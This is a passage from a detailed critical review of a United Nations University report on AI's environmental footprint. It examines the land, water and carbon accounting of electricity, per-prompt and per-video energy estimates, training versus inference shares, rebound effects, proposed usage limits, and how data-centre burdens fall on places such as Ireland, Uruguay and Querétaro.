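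A comparison from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, is more favourable to renewables. In *What is the environmental footprint of each energy technology?*, Bonadio (2021) writes that they beat fossil fuels on almost every measure of land use, water use, air pollution and climate impact. The bureau campaigns for renewable energy, so this conclusion is unsurprising, though it developed the comparison with industry representatives as well as other campaigners. The conclusion agrees with the table above on the water use of wind and solar, but not of bioenergy.

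The Bielefeld researcher David Kappel criticised the UN report for neglecting solar power and the land that fossil fuels use. He is right about the report's discussion of trade-offs, which uses bioenergy, hydropower and onshore wind as examples and never compares solar power with coal. He is less clearly right about the calculation, because the report defines the land footprint to include fuel extraction, and the 2019 table it uses has land values for coal, oil and gas.

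### Counting the land

Of the three footprints, land depends most on what the analyst counts. *Land-use intensity of electricity production and tomorrow's energy landscape* defines the land used by wind power in two ways. The *footprint* area is the ground under the turbine pads and access roads. The *spacing* area is all the land inside the wind farm's boundary, including the fields between the turbines, where farmers can usually still grow crops or graze animals.

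The American estimates in the table differ by a factor of 97, depending on the method. If wind farms generated all 945 TWh that data centres could use in 2030, their turbines and roads would cover about 1,240 square kilometres, but at landscape scale the farms would affect about 120,000. The UN report's total for the world's average electricity mix, 14,500 square kilometres, lies between the two.

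The larger measure is useful for judging effects on birds, forest habitat or the view, because turbines affect more than the ground they stand on, while the smaller one shows how much farmland a data centre displaces. The two measures also differ for gas, because wells are spread out too. Shale gas covers 0.19 square kilometres per terawatt-hour but affects 5.1 at landscape scale, so comparing whole wind farms with only the well pads of a gas field would be unfair.

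Ristic and colleagues appear to have counted the whole area of wind farms. They also gave offshore wind the same land footprint as onshore wind, although turbines at sea occupy hardly any land. If the UN report uses the same offshore assumption, it overstates the land footprint of electricity in countries such as Britain that have many offshore turbines.

The land bioenergy needs depends mainly on where the fuel comes from. The hundredfold increase over coal matches the American estimates almost exactly for coal from surface mines, while for coal from underground mines the increase would be over a thousandfold. But these high values assume that the crops or trees are grown for fuel. A power station that burns sawdust or straw left over from another industry needs little extra land, and a single average for bioenergy doesn't show this difference.

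Analysts also have to decide how to treat time. The 2019 paper took its land values from *Energy Sprawl or Energy Efficiency* (McDonald and colleagues, 2009), which measured the area needed to produce one terawatt-hour every year. For energy crops that area was 433 to 654 square kilometres, but the 2019 paper lists 14.4 to 21.8. Its values for coal, nuclear and geothermal power are also one thirtieth of the 2009 values. Ristic and colleagues presumably divided by 30 because a site can produce electricity for about 30 years.

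A 300-square-kilometre plantation that supplies one terawatt-hour a year for 30 years has a land footprint of 300 square kilometres per terawatt-hour by the annual method, and 10 by the lifetime method. The lifetime method is a fair way to compare technologies if analysts use it for all of them. But only the annual method gives the area that a data centre's electricity supply occupies at any one time. Readers will picture that area when they see the report's comparison of 14,500 square kilometres with Jakarta.

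The division by 30 probably explains why the land figures in the UN report are so much larger than those in the 2019 paper. Britain gets roughly a seventh of its electricity from bioenergy. At the undivided values, bioenergy alone would give each terawatt-hour of British electricity a land footprint of 62 to 93 square kilometres, or four to six times the world average of 15.3. Aczel and colleagues put Britain's footprint at more than four times the average. Bioenergy supplies only about 2% of the world's electricity, but at the undivided values it would contribute 9 to 13 of the 15.3 square kilometres. Using the undivided values for every source would give a world average above 20, so the report probably uses lower ones for some. Still, these figures suggest that most of the report's land footprint comes from growing fuel, and that Britain's high figure comes more from burning wood than from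 wind turbines.

### One terawatt-hour in three countries

A data centre that draws 114 megawatts around the clock uses one terawatt-hour a year. On the authors' averages, its footprints would depend on the country like this:

| | United States | Sweden | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon (tonnes CO2e) | 346,000 | 38,000–51,000 | 97,000 |
| Water (billion litres) | 3.4–5.6 | 21 | 29 |
| Land (km²) | under 15 | 31–61 | about 45 |

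Moving the data centre from the United States to Sweden would avoid about 300,000 tonnes of CO2e and add 15 to 17 billion litres to its water footprint, or 50 to 60 litres for each kilogram of CO2e avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how scarce water is near the Swedish dams and whether the move would actually increase water use, since about as much water evaporates from the reservoirs with or without the data centre.

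Brazil's electricity has larger carbon and water footprints than Sweden's, and its land footprint could be larger or smaller. These figures give little reason to prefer Brazil, even though the report uses it as an example of clean electricity with hidden environmental impacts. Sweden is harder to judge because it offers the largest carbon saving.

### Average and marginal electricity

The figures above are for *average* electricity, so they divide the grid's whole footprint among all its customers. *Marginal* electricity is what power stations generate only because of one additional customer. In the short run it comes from plants that can increase their output, and over several years it also comes from plants that companies build or decide not to close.

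When demand rises, dams and nuclear reactors rarely supply much of the extra electricity, because rainfall limits what a dam can generate over a year and reactors usually run close to full power already. If the Swedish data centre uses one terawatt-hour that Sweden would otherwise have exported, a gas plant in a neighbouring country might make up the difference, adding about 490,000 tonnes of CO2e and using one billion litres of water. The carbon footprint would then be about ten times the Swedish average and the water footprint one twentieth of it, so the data centre looks bad for the climate and good for water, the reverse of what the averages suggest.

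If the operator instead pays for a new wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, the extra terawatt-hour adds about 11,000 tonnes of CO2e and five million litres of water, a large improvement on both averages. But the wind farm won't always produce electricity when the data centre needs it, so gas plants or dams will cover some hours and the true result will lie in between.

Many data centres could plausibly run on a mix of new gas and solar power. If each supplies half, a kilowatt-hour has a footprint of about 270 grams of CO2e and 0.7 litres of water, and a terawatt-hour takes about eight square kilometres of land, counting only the ground covered. All three figures are below the report's world averages, and the water figure is 93% lower. The carbon footprint is still substantial, and nearly all of it comes from the gas.

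In other places, the marginal carbon footprint can be higher than the average. In *Why India must plan for AI data centres’ energy and water footprint*, Malik and Elango (2026) expect electricity demand from India's data centres to rise nearly fivefold by 2030. They warn that this day-and-night demand could slow the move away from fossil fuels. Solar panels cannot meet it after dark without storage. If coal plants supplied all of the extra electricity, its carbon footprint would be 820 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with an Indian average of about 640.

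The authors mention the distinction only in passing, in a caption to a chart of the world's electricity supply. They write that the mix helps explain why the "marginal electricity used by AI" often still has substantial footprints. But a chart of the average mix cannot show which plants respond to new demand. The Clover coal plant in Virginia, whose closure was postponed, better illustrates marginal electricity.

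Anyone can calculate an average from published statistics, and the shares of all customers add up to the total. A marginal estimate requires a judgement about what would have happened without the data centre, and reasonable people will judge differently. An average suits the question of how much of today's footprint belongs to data centres, but a government deciding whether to approve another data centre needs the marginal figure, even if it is only a rough range.

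### Location-based and market-based accounting

Companies can calculate the carbon footprint of their electricity from the average emissions of the grid where the data centre stands (*location-based* accounting) or from the electricity contracts and certificates they have bought (*market-based* accounting). They often report a market-based footprint that is much smaller than the location-based one.

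A data centre in Poland that used one terawatt-hour a year would have a location-based total of about 550,000 tonnes of CO2e, because the carbon footprint of Polish electricity is 30% above the world average. If the company buys certificates for one terawatt-hour of Polish wind power, its market-based total falls to zero by the usual convention, which ignores the emissions from making the turbines. This can happen without any change to the wires or the power stations. If the certificates come from a wind farm that was already running, other customers lose the right to claim its electricity, and total emissions stay the same. If a bank financed a new wind farm because of the contract, the purchase may have reduced emissions.

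Aczel and colleagues use grid averages throughout, and recommend that companies report both a location-based and a global-average estimate. Under this approach, a company can't erase its reported footprint by buying certificates, but it also gets no credit for paying for new clean power. Market-based accounting, which counts such purchases, can also hide the trade-off with water. The Swedish data centre's water footprint would fall from 21 billion litres to five million if its owner could count a wind contract. Neither method shows whether a purchase led to a new power station, which a reader needs to know to judge whether it made any difference.

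### The same carbon intensity in 2025 and 2030

The United Nations University report uses 422 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour for both its starting year and 2030, so its 2030 total assumes that grids get no cleaner. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, as Kitson describes it, projects that data centres' emissions will rise by only 70% while their electricity use doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by 15%. A 70% rise from the report's starting figure of 189 million tonnes gives about 320 million tonnes, while 15% lower emissions per kilowatt-hour across its projected 945 TWh gives about 340 million. If the agency is right about the grid, the report's 399 million tonnes is roughly a fifth too high. The comparison is approximate, because the agency projects carbon dioxide while the report includes other greenhouse gases.

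Keeping the averages fixed also hides the effect that the report emphasizes most. If cutting carbon changes the water and land footprints, a cleaner grid in 2030 should have different values for all three. Suppose wind and solar, in equal parts, replace coal for a tenth of the world's electricity. With the values in the table of sources, the average carbon footprint falls by 19% and the water footprint by 2%. The land footprint hardly changes if the coal came from surface mines and only the ground under the turbines counts. If the whole landscape around the turbines counts, the land footprint rises by about 40%.

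## What one use of AI consumes, and whether efficiency lowers the total

Aczel and colleagues put the electricity used to sort an email as spam at 0.002 watt-hours (Wh), a chat reply at 0.42 Wh, an image at 2.9 Wh and a demanding video clip at 415 Wh. Each figure comes from a study, but the studies used different methods and tested few of the products that most people use. Scaled up to the whole world, the chat, image and video use in the report accounts for only about 2% of the electricity it estimates AI uses. The energy needed for each reply has fallen quickly, but AI's total energy use has still risen. The report attributes this to the rebound effect, which is plausible, but the evidence so far fits other explanations about as well.

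### The studies behind the four figures

The spam figure and the image figure come from the same experiments. In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) ran 88 openly available models on a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips and measured the energy consumed for every 1,000 uses. Models that sort text into categories averaged 0.002 Wh per use. Image models averaged 2.9 Wh, but a few models with high energy use raised that average. The median was 1.35 Wh and the highest was 11.5 Wh, so the report's figure for a "typical" image is about twice the median.

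The report also says that an image takes 60 times as much energy as a short text answer. In these experiments a text answer was ten tokens long, a handful of words. An image takes about seven times as much energy as the report's own figure for a chat reply.

Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025) ran 17 open image models on one desktop graphics card for *The Hidden Cost of an Image*. Median energy use ranged from 0.086 to 4.08 Wh per image, depending on the model. Doubling the resolution multiplied energy use by 1.3 to 4.7, while longer prompts made no significant difference. Some of the best pictures came from the models that used the least energy. Aczel and colleagues misquote this study once, when they write that the most energy-intensive model takes over 2,000 times the energy of short text generation. That ratio is for text classification, and the ratio for generating a ten-token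 answer is about 87.

The chat figure is an estimate, because outsiders cannot meter OpenAI's servers. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) used public data on how fast OpenAI's GPT-4o model answers, assumed which servers it runs on, and multiplied the time per answer by the servers' power. For a question of 100 tokens and an answer of 300, the result was 0.42 Wh, give or take 0.13. The paper also assumed each server handles eight requests at once. If it handled 16 at the same speed, the figure would halve.

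The video figure comes from *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025). The researchers ran seven open video models on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest, Wan2.1-14B, took 31 minutes and 415 Wh to make an 81-frame clip lasting a little over five seconds. A smaller version of the same model used about 90 Wh, and the lightest model used 0.14 Wh to make a short, low-resolution clip. The researchers used public code without two known shortcuts, which offer savings by factors of about 1.6 and 1.3. If both savings applied in full, the 415 Wh would fall to about 200 Wh. The researchers did not test commercial systems such as OpenAI's Sora.

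### Newer figures for text, and the cost of reasoning

Using Google's own measurements, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They counted the AI chips, the rest of each server, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling, but not training, the outside network or the user's device. The narrower measure common in earlier studies would have given 0.10 Wh.

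OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh without explaining how he got the number. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure, a simulated median of 0.31 Wh for large open models. All the researchers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low numbers, but their estimates are mostly in line with independent measurements. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, they estimated 0.39 Wh, and the academic benchmark ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh.

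Much of the disagreement with older, higher figures comes from batching, in which a chip processes many requests together and its power use is spread across them. One benchmark that ran requests one at a time measured about 1 Wh per query for a smaller Llama model, while ML.ENERGY, which batches requests, measured 0.04 Wh for the same model.

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, use far more.

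| Use | Wh | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, short exchange | 0.10 | Estimate from response speed |
| Gemini, median text prompt | 0.24 | Google's measurement |
| Large open models, ordinary answer | 0.31 | Simulation |
| ChatGPT, average query | 0.34 | Company statement, no method |
| GPT-4o, short exchange | 0.42 | Estimate from response speed |
| Large open models, long reasoning answer | 3.9 | Simulation |
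| OpenAI's o3, short exchange | 7.0 | Estimate from response speed |
| DeepSeek-R1, very long answer on newer chips | 7.5 | Benchmark measurement |
| OpenAI's o3, long prompt | 39 | Estimate from response speed |

Aczel and colleagues call their figure of 0.42 Wh per prompt conservative. It is a little high for a short reply, but it may be too low for estimating the energy used by billions of prompts, because that total depends on the average, which a few long answers raise well above the median. In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary queries average 0.73 Wh each once spare machines and networking are included. If one query in ten is a long reasoning task, the average rises to 1.7 Wh. At those averages, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day would use between 670 and 1,550 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, compared with the report's 383 GWh.

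Agents push the average up further because one job can involve dozens of calls to a model. Fifty calls, each as long as the simulated reasoning answer, would use about 200 Wh, half as much as the demanding video. Oviedo and colleagues leave out the energy used by an agent's tools, such as web searches. All the figures in the table are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't reflect the efficiency gains or the spread of agents since then.

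### Why video takes so much energy

A video model starts with random noise and cleans it up over many steps until a clip appears. It treats the clip as a set of small patches. In the Wan2.1 model, a patch covers 16 by 16 pixels and about four frames:

patches = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

A clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1,280 pixels has 76,500 patches. To keep the picture consistent, the model compares every patch with every other one, which makes about 5.9 billion pairs in each of its layers at every step. Doubling the number of frames roughly doubles the patches and quadruples the pairs, so it uses roughly four times the energy. Doubling both height and width quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the energy by about 16. Energy rises only in proportion to the number of cleaning steps, because each step repeats the same work.

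Aczel and colleagues use this rule to show how much lower settings would save. It slightly overstates the savings, because some of the model's work grows only in proportion to the number of patches. According to Delavande and colleagues' formulas for the smaller Wan2.1 model, comparing pairs of patches makes up about 84% of the computation for the full clip. The last column below also includes the rest of the computation.

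| Change to the clip | Energy left, by the report's rule | Energy left, with the other work |
|---|---|---|
| 40 frames instead of 81 | 25% | 31% |
| Half the height and half the width | 6% | 9% |
| All of these | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| All of these, and half the steps | 0.8% | 1.8% |

So the 90 Wh clip would take about 8 Wh at half the height and width. The larger model would save somewhat less, because its wider layers do more of the other computation. Lowering the resolution is still good advice. It makes the picture blurrier, but few other settings available to a user save nearly as much energy.

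### Training, and how much of AI's energy it takes

The report's training estimates become less certain with each generation of OpenAI's models. David Patterson and colleagues published the 1.3 GWh figure for GPT-3 in 2021, according to Jegham and colleagues. The 50 to 70 GWh figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, but it implies a believable number of chips. The midpoint, 60 GWh over 100 days, averages 25 megawatts. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) describes the usual method of estimating power use, which is to assume a server draws about 75% of its rated power, then add 10% for cooling and other overheads at a large company's site. On those assumptions, 25 megawatts would run about 37,000 A100 chips continuously.

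The 100 GWh for GPT-5 is a guess. Aczel and colleagues say that no data exist and that they scaled up from the two earlier models. But GPT-4 took about 47 times as much energy as GPT-3, and another step of that size would bring GPT-5 to 2,800 GWh. Their estimate implies growth slowed sharply, and they don't explain why they chose 100 GWh.

The United Nations University report also praises OpenAI for disclosing the energy used to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and gives it as 2.5 million kilowatt-hours. The training section of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time and no energy figure. Somebody seems to have calculated the energy from the chip time. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found that a server with eight H100 chips drew at most 8.48 kilowatts, or 1.06 per chip. Multiplying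 by 2.1 million hours and adding 12% for overheads gives 2.5 million kilowatt-hours. The number is sound, but it is a weaker example of openness than the report suggests, because an outsider could estimate the energy only by using somebody else's measurements of the hardware.

The claim that inference takes 80 to 90% of AI's energy also has weaker support than it appears to. Aczel and colleagues cite Jegham and colleagues, who wrote that inference can account for "up to 90%" of one model's lifetime energy. That share is plausible for a popular model. If a year of ChatGPT prompts uses 383 GWh and training uses 60 GWh, inference accounts for 86% of the total. But companies also train models that they never release and run many experiments, so inference's share of a whole company's AI energy use is likely to be lower.

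Company figures for inference's share vary widely. Luccioni and colleagues trace a range of 80 to 90% to Amazon's cloud business, which was describing demand for computing, not energy. Google attributed 60% of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021 to inference. Meta attributed about a third of its machine-learning carbon footprint to inference. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) cites a different measure, by which inference took 70% of the power capacity of Meta's AI systems. All these figures predate the chatbot boom or describe only part of the industry.

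Inference probably uses more energy than training, but the report's share of "80 to 90%" is more precise than the evidence allows. Of the 93 terawatt-hours (TWh) that the report gives for AI in 2025, training would take 9 to 19 TWh under the report's range and 37 TWh under Google's old split. The split matters for policy because how people use a finished model does not directly change the energy already spent on training it.

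### Where the other 98% goes

The report's sums for everyday use are correct:

- **ChatGPT text:** 383 GWh a year.
- **Images:** 300 million a day at 2.9 Wh come to 318 GWh.
- **Video:** 25 million clips a day, a fifth of them at 415 Wh and the rest at 90, come to 1,414 GWh.

ChatGPT, image generation and video generation together use 2.1 TWh, or 2.3% of the 93 TWh that Gartner estimates for AI servers. That share overstates how much the report has accounted for, because the video total is a scenario for the near future and the 300 million images are an assumption based on an estimate of 34 million a day in 2023. Without video, the share is less than 1%.

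More chatting cannot plausibly account for the gap. At 0.42 Wh per prompt, people would have to send about 600 billion prompts a day, or about 75 for every person on Earth, to use 93 TWh a year.

AI answers in web search account for some of it. Aczel and colleagues calculate that five trillion searches a year at 3 Wh each would take 15 TWh, but they also cite recent estimates of 0.05 to 0.3 Wh for an AI answer. At those values, adding an AI answer to every search would take 0.25 to 1.5 TWh a year. Training and experiments could account for much more, as the range above shows. Other chatbots and businesses that build models into their own software also add to the total, as do agents and long reasoning tasks, which a figure for short replies doesn't cover.

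Much AI also runs without anyone typing a prompt, in recommendations, advertising and translation. According to *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, machine learning already accounted for 10 to 15% of Google's energy use between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

Part of the gap may come from an overestimate. If many AI servers stand idle, the forecasters assumed too high a load, and the true total is below 93 TWh. Only the operators could say how large each part of the gap is. Until they do, multiplying a per-use figure by the number of users is a poor way to estimate AI's total footprint, and the report is right to use a separate estimate for its headline numbers.

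### What shorter answers would save

The report's "concise mode", which shortens exchanges, would save about a quarter of ChatGPT's electricity, or 87 to 98 GWh a year. That is roughly 0.1% of the electricity all AI used in 2025. Someone who sends eight prompts a day, the average given by Jegham and colleagues, would save 0.3 kWh a year, as much as a 1,000-watt heater uses in 18 minutes.

Most of this saving would come from shorter answers. A model processes the whole question in one pass but produces its answer one token at a time, and in most uses producing the answer takes more energy. Dropping "please" from a request, as Madani has suggested, therefore saves almost no energy, and asking for a brief answer saves a little more.

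Users can reduce their energy use through what they ask for and which model they choose. Skipping one 415 Wh video saves as much energy as 16 months of concise prompts. The same short exchange takes about 70 times as much energy with o3 as with GPT-4.1 nano. But users rarely see these differences, and the company usually sets the default model and length. This supports the German critics who thought the report placed too much responsibility on users and too little on companies.

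### When efficiency raises the total

Total energy is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. Whether efficiency lowers it depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut of 1% raises use by about 1%. Suppose that engineers halve the energy per task and the price halves too:

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy |
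|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

Only the last row is a Jevons paradox. In the first row people take back part of the saving, but the total still falls.

Halving the electricity used would not normally halve the price, because customers also pay for chips, buildings and staff. If electricity made up a tenth of the price, halving its use would lower the price by 5%. Even at a price elasticity of 1.5, use would then rise by only 8% and total energy would fall by 46%. Better cooling is an improvement of this kind, but a faster model can lower the price much more because it saves chip time as well as electricity. Oviedo and colleagues expect gains from smaller models, better scheduling and faster chips, most of which would save both.

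Their paper also offers historical evidence against alarm. A 1999 forecast put the internet's share of America's electricity at half by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%. A 2015 forecast put the electricity use of the world's data centres at 8,000 TWh in 2030, about eight times what the International Energy Agency now expects. Both forecasters underestimated efficiency. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend growth in computing, but it doesn't show that efficiency reduced the total. Cheap computing also made video streaming and social media possible, and nobody knows how much electricity data centres would have used if computing had stayed expensive. Even before ChatGPT, efficiency was no longer holding consumption steady at the largest companies. Luccioni and colleagues note that the electricity use of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft more than doubled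 between 2017 and 2021.

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. Data centres' total electricity use still grew by 17% in 2025. Jegham and colleagues describe this pattern as the Jevons paradox, but they do not separate the effect of lower prices from that of other changes. Models also became more useful, companies added them to products that people already had, and investors paid for much of the expansion. Many users pay nothing for a chatbot, so lower costs affect them only indirectly, for example when a company raises the limit on free use.

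Oviedo and colleagues think that foreseeable improvements could cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. The UN report projects that AI's electricity use will grow fourfold by 2030. If both happen, and the gains apply to all of AI, the amount of work AI does will grow by a factor of roughly 30 to 80. If lower prices alone caused that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.5 to 1.7. Since some of the growth will come from better models and new products, the true elasticity would be lower, and it could be below 1.

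Efficiency gains can also go toward longer answers instead of more answers. In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, modest improvements cut the energy for a billion ordinary queries from 0.73 to 0.33 GWh. If a tenth of the queries then become long reasoning tasks, the total rises to 0.8 GWh. Developers have good reason to make that trade, because longer reasoning can improve accuracy. According to OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B scored 50% on a 2025 mathematics competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 93% at its highest. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) states that operational improvements now go toward greater capability instead of lower energy use, though it presents this as background and does not test it.

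The best argument for the report's conclusion is that AI companies are short of chips and grid connections. A company with 100 megawatts and a queue of customers will use all 100, and if its model becomes twice as efficient, the company will serve twice as many people. As long as the shortage lasts, efficiency changes how much work the industry does with its electricity but has little effect on how much electricity it uses. This argument does not depend on the Jevons paradox, and it suggests that Aczel and colleagues are probably right that efficiency alone will not reduce the total in the next few years. The report does not provide the evidence on prices and demand needed to support Madani's stronger claim that the extra use far outweighs the savings.

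### Limits on tokens, resolution and electricity

Aczel and colleagues want budgets in tokens, chip-hours or kilowatt-hours, as well as explicit limits on the resolution and length of what AI produces. Jegham and colleagues want governments to encourage a maximum footprint for each use.

An energy budget works however much demand grows as tasks become more efficient, because it caps the total kilowatt-hours a company may use. Limits on video also make sense on technical grounds, because the last increase in resolution takes the most energy.

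Tokens are a poor thing to limit, though. Jegham and colleagues estimate that the energy used for a 300-token answer varies by a factor of about 340 between models, but a token cap would treat all models the same. It could even backfire by favouring a large model that answers briefly over a much smaller one that matches or beats it by reasoning at length. A maximum per use doesn't limit the number of uses, and an agent can split one job into many small requests.

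A cap on resolution would apply to surgical training videos and joke clips alike. It would also be hard to enforce, because anyone with a good graphics card can run an open model at home, and most AI images already come from open models. Low-resolution defaults would avoid most of these problems. People who needed a sharper clip could still choose one, and the many people who never change their settings would save energy without noticing.

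Such limits would affect only a small part of AI's total electricity use, however well they worked. Banning all the video in the report's scenario would save 1.4 TWh a year, equal to 1.5% of AI's electricity use in 2025. A company-wide limit in kilowatt-hours would also cover training runs, use by business customers and idle machines. Outsiders could check that the company was keeping to the limit only if it metered and published its AI electricity use.

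## Who bears the costs and who gets the benefits

Aczel and colleagues argue that AI's burdens and benefits go to different people. Ireland's electricity statistics are good evidence that data centres can strain the places that host them. The report's evidence on water disputes and electronic waste is weaker, and Aczel and colleagues misread the article they cite for the claim that two countries hold 90% of AI computing capacity. Better data suggest that much of the inequality is within rich countries, between the people who live beside data centres and everyone else.

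Within host countries, the authors contrast the government's gains with the strain on people near the data centre. They also contrast countries that have AI data centres with those that rent computing power, mine the minerals or take in the scrap.

### Ireland's electricity

According to the UN report, data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023. The share rose to 22% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, according to the CSO, Ireland's statistics office. In 2025, data centres still used more than urban households (18%) but less than urban and rural households combined (28%).

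Ireland's total electricity consumption rose by 34% between 2015 and 2025, and data centres accounted for 77% of the increase. All other customers combined used only 8% more in 2025 than in 2015. The strain around the capital is greater than the national share suggests, as data centres use roughly half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

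The growth of Ireland's data centres has slowed, from 31% in 2022 to 10% in both 2024 and 2025. It may pick up again. An Irish parliamentary committee heard in September that data centres could use about 35% of the country's electricity by 2035 (The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026)).

These figures cover all data centres, and nobody publishes AI's share. Irish data centres used 7.7 TWh in 2025, but they already used 5.3 TWh in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Over two thirds of the 2025 load therefore predates the chatbot boom, though operators may since have switched some of that capacity to AI. Ireland shows the effect of concentrated data centres on a small grid more clearly than it shows the effect of AI.

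The report's account of a pause in data centre connections around Dublin was out of date when it appeared. Aczel and colleagues cite a trade magazine from August 2024 and write that EirGrid, the grid operator, had paused new approvals in the region until 2028. In 2021 the regulator told the grid operators to connect a data centre only if this suited the needs of the electricity system. It never imposed a formal ban, but the law firm William Fry describes the result as a de facto moratorium.

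In December 2025, six months before the UN report, the regulator replaced that instruction with a new policy (Arthur Cox, 2025). Large data centres can now apply for a grid connection if they provide on-demand generation on site or nearby and add new renewable power equal to at least 80% of their annual use (DLA Piper, 2026). New connections in Dublin are not guaranteed. The regulator still considers the region under "significant pressures", and the grid operators make the final decision on each application (The Irish Times, *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market*, 2025).

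The new policy may reduce strain on the grid but add to air pollution near data centres, because power stations that run on demand usually burn gas. Three environmental groups are challenging the policy in the High Court because it lets data centres rely on fossil fuels, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). The regulator's lawyers replied that its main job is to keep the supply secure and that it had not broken climate law (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation*, 2026).

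### Three disputes over water

The UN report presents its water cases in photo captions, with little detail.

Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer used 84 million litres of water in 2021, four to seven times the earlier estimates. The amount is modest for an industrial site. It would supply about 1,800 people at 130 litres each a day, a typical figure for Dutch homes, or 11,500 people at the 20 litres a day that Aczel and colleagues use for Sub-Saharan Africa. The farmers who objected still had a reasonable complaint, because a local council can't weigh a project properly when the forecast is that inaccurate, and the extra use came in a drought year. The 2021 figure doesn't establish what the site uses now.

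In Uruguay, a drought in 2023 left Montevideo's tap water too salty to drink safely, and people protested against Google's plan for a data centre that would have used 7.6 million litres of water a day for cooling. Google later switched to a smaller, air-cooled project and began building in 2024.

The press release that UNRIC reproduces cites Uruguay as an example of what happens when water systems have to "absorb workloads that serve users elsewhere". Google had not yet built its data centre there in 2023, so no such workload existed. Uruguay is better evidence that public pressure can change a design before construction. The redesign spared the local water supply, but it would probably increase the data centre's water footprint as the report measures it, because the report counts only the water used to produce electricity.

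Querétaro, in central Mexico, is the hardest case to judge. Aczel and colleagues print a satellite image of a shrunken reservoir and write that the region's growing data centres are drawing on limited supplies. They don't say how much water the data centres use. The image is evidence of a long drought, but it doesn't show how much water went to data centres rather than to farms, factories and homes. Without that figure, nobody can say whether data centres are a major or minor cause of the shortage, and residents have good reason to want it before more sites open.

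Mir Matin, one of the authors, says in the press release that data centres and severe water stress tend to occur in the same regions "in some instances". His caution is appropriate, because three disputes are too few to show how common those instances are.

### Where the AI computers are, and who runs them

Aczel and colleagues write that only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and that over 90% of "these facilities" are in the United States and China. Elsewhere in the report, the 90% refers to capacity. In their source, a June 2025 New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald, the 90% is for the share of such data centres that American and Chinese companies operate, wherever they are located.

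The underlying research is *AI Compute Sovereignty* by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), which examines how much AI computing equipment is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. It covers nine large cloud providers, which rent out computing power and together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers found 132 hubs (clusters of large, linked data centres) equipped for AI in 33 countries, one more than in the newspaper article.

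| Measure | United States | China | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud hubs, by location | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 | 36% |
| AI cloud hubs, by the operator's nationality | 87 of 132 | 39 of 132 | 95% |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | about 90% |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, and describes May 2025. So it is wrong that 90% of the facilities are in two countries, but the claim about capacity is roughly right. That seems to be an accident, since the article cited for it doesn't measure capacity by location. The two measures differ so much because a hub in Brazil with a few older chips counts as one facility, the same as a giant site in Texas.

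The census also leaves out smaller local providers and the data centres that companies build for their own use. The hub counts are from the end of 2024, although Aczel and colleagues date them to late 2025.

Ownership has become more concentrated since then. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Hosting a data centre doesn't necessarily give a country control of it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. A host country could supply the power and water for such a site while its operator remained subject to American law.

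The location of the chips complicates the report's argument. If about three quarters of the computing is in the United States, then most of the noise, water use and strain on the grid is probably there too, so the country that gains most from AI also bears most of the local burden. Comparisons between countries also miss how unevenly the burdens and benefits may be shared within one, for example between a family living beside a data centre in Virginia and a shareholder in Seattle. Greenhouse gases, however, warm the climate for everyone, including people in the more than 150 countries with no AI data centres.

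### The cost of going without

Researchers and start-ups in those countries feel the lack of computing power most. The New York Times article describes Qhala, a Kenyan company building a language model for African languages. It rents computing power outside Africa, and its staff cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Nicolás Wolovick, who runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing hubs from a converted university room, says his best students regularly leave for countries where they can get chips. According to one survey of large supercomputers, a single institute at Harvard has more computing power than all the African-owned facilities in Africa combined.

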